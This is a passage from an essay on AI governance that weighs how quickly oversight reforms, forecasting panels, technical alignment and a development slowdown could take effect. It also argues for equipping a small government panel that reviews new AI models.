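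Current proposals for oversight would take effect in time if the superforecasters are right, but too late if the AI Futures Project is right. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in the US Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December 2026. One is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in December 2026, they would not begin until June 2028. When the evaluators started work, AI would already have replaced the best researchers on the AI Futures Project's forecast, while the superforecasters' date would still be about 19 years away.

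Institutions can take much longer to adopt new habits than new laws. After the Gulf War of 1991, General Norman Schwarzkopf complained that American intelligence had no standard method for making predictions. The agencies' analytic standards of 2007 still didn't cover probabilities, and only the 2015 edition attached numbers to words such as "likely". But governments can act fast when their leaders want something. In 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models ten days after its executive order on AI, and within three months agencies had finished the review framework the order called for.

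Someone unsure which timeline to believe should therefore favour quick reforms. Suppose one reform takes six months and helps on either timeline, while another takes five years and helps only if the later dates are right. If the two timelines are equally likely, the slow reform has to be twice as valuable as the quick one to be an equally good choice. If the early dates have an 80 percent chance of being right, it has to be five times as valuable.

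### Alignment research and a slowdown

The same money and political effort could go to technical alignment or to slowing AI development. The entries below are judgments rather than measurements.

| | Better collective judgment | Technical alignment | Slowing AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to effect | Weeks for one panel, years for an agency | Months for a method that works, unknown for unsolved problems | Days for an export control, years for a treaty |
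| What it depends on | Access to evidence, legal power, and trustworthy AI if AI helps | Developers who will pay for it, and enough time | Governments that agree to it and can detect cheating |
| Value if the other two fail | Some dangerous releases caught, better preparation | High if fully solved, though people could still misuse AI | A delay |

Alignment research has an advantage in adoption because a company that discovers a better training method can use it in its next model without persuading government officials. A method that works will also keep working even if officials are incompetent. Of the three, better judgment depends most on other people, because its value comes mainly from what they do with it. If nobody can align powerful AI and nobody will slow down, a well-calibrated regulator can estimate the danger more accurately but can do little to reduce it.

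A slowdown would make better judgment much more valuable. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) argues that slowing an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, would delay many pivotal moments at once and give institutions time to understand and react. Reforms take time to set up, so doubling the time available more than doubles the time a reform can be in use. If a new oversight body takes 18 months to start and the critical decisions come in 24, it has six months to do useful work. If a slowdown delays those decisions to 48 months, it has 30 months, five times as many. The body's knowledge of AI would also take longer to become outdated.

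A slowdown in AI development may also depend on better judgment. Forethought thinks that most decision-makers, including the leaders of the United States and China, would want to slow a very rapid intelligence explosion, because an economy that doubled every six months could easily remove them from power. If they are not slowing down now, perhaps they don't expect such an explosion. In that case, accurate beliefs about the danger would be the easiest route to a slowdown, and possibly the only one.

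Governments can act on AI without first improving their judgment. They sometimes act after a disaster, and one of Samotin and colleagues' interviewees thought that it generally takes something like the attacks of 11 September 2001 to make intelligence agencies look for new methods. The American export controls of June 2026 also took models off the market without any improvement in how officials reason. Better forecasters also do not necessarily favour caution. Superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament thought human extinction much less likely than the experts did, so a government that trusted superforecasters more might well decide that it was safe to hurry.

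Even two governments that both see the danger may race. Suppose each gets 3 points a month when both go slowly, 1 when both race, and 5 when it races secretly while the other goes slowly. Compared with both going slowly, a government that cheats gains 2 points a month until the other finds out and races too, then loses 2 a month. It gains overall if the cheating stays hidden for more than half of the remaining time. Forethought is fairly optimistic because spies would probably notice a large acceleration, and because countries that deal with each other repeatedly find it easier to cooperate. But during a very fast intelligence explosion, there might be little time left to punish a cheat. Inspectors who detect cheating quickly would make it less worthwhile, while better forecasting would have little effect on this incentive.

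The strongest case for combining better judgment with slower AI development is that a few well-informed leaders might agree to a modest delay, which would give other institutions time to improve. For this to work, only a handful of institutions would need better judgment soon.

### Equipping a few key bodies

The US government's review of new AI models is the obvious place to start. At the pace of six models in three months, it would cover about 24 a year. If each member of a five-person panel spent eight hours per model making independent estimates, the total would be 960 hours a year, about half of one full-time job. If each review included five questions with answers due in six months, the panel would have 60 scored questions after a year, all from the first six months of reviews. That is enough to identify a badly overconfident member, but probably not enough to rank five good ones.

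Such a panel doesn't need a crowd like Cosmic Bazaar's, because AI systems now forecast short-term questions about as well as superforecasters. The panel could collect AI forecasts overnight and compare them with its members' estimates. But officials might not use those forecasts, and Forethought expects adoption to become one of the main constraints on such tools.

The older programmes mostly produced forecasts and then looked for readers, but some newer ones involve the intended readers from the start. Ingber describes a Swedish site, Glimt, where members of the public forecast questions set by Ukrainian officials, and some of the results go into Ukraine's intelligence analysis. The German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung holds workshops with government bodies about the strategic questions that worry them, then turns the warning signs they identify into forecasting questions. The Federation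 of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* proposes that US agencies help write the questions and that the forecasts go into briefings officials already read. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, likewise present forecasting as an addition to analysts' existing methods, which is less ambitious than replacing them but threatens fewer careers.

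AI companies and legislatures need the same help. Forethought recommends showing leading AI companies and governments early on that AI can give good advice, so that they start investing in it before the most consequential decisions. It also suggests giving companies, governments and opposition parties powerful tools at about the same time, so that each can check the others. Equipping only the executive branch would be quicker but would help a government outmanoeuvre the people meant to restrain it.

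A temporary arrangement can start before everyone agrees on a permanent one. Forethought gives the example of Intelsat, the first global communications satellite network, which governments founded under interim agreements. Talks on permanent agreements began five years later and took another four to produce results, but governments could start the network without waiting for them. A forecasting panel with a two-year expiry date could begin the same way, and opponents would have less reason to fight it.

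The panel's estimates would still need to be tied to a decision. An agency could commit in advance to ask for 30 more days of testing whenever the panel's median estimate of the chance of a serious attack exceeds 5 percent, unless the responsible official explains in writing why not. A developer could refuse, because the scheme under the June executive order is voluntary, but the refusal would at least be deliberate. The best time to agree on such a rule is before the first review, when each side can still expect the forecasts to support its view.
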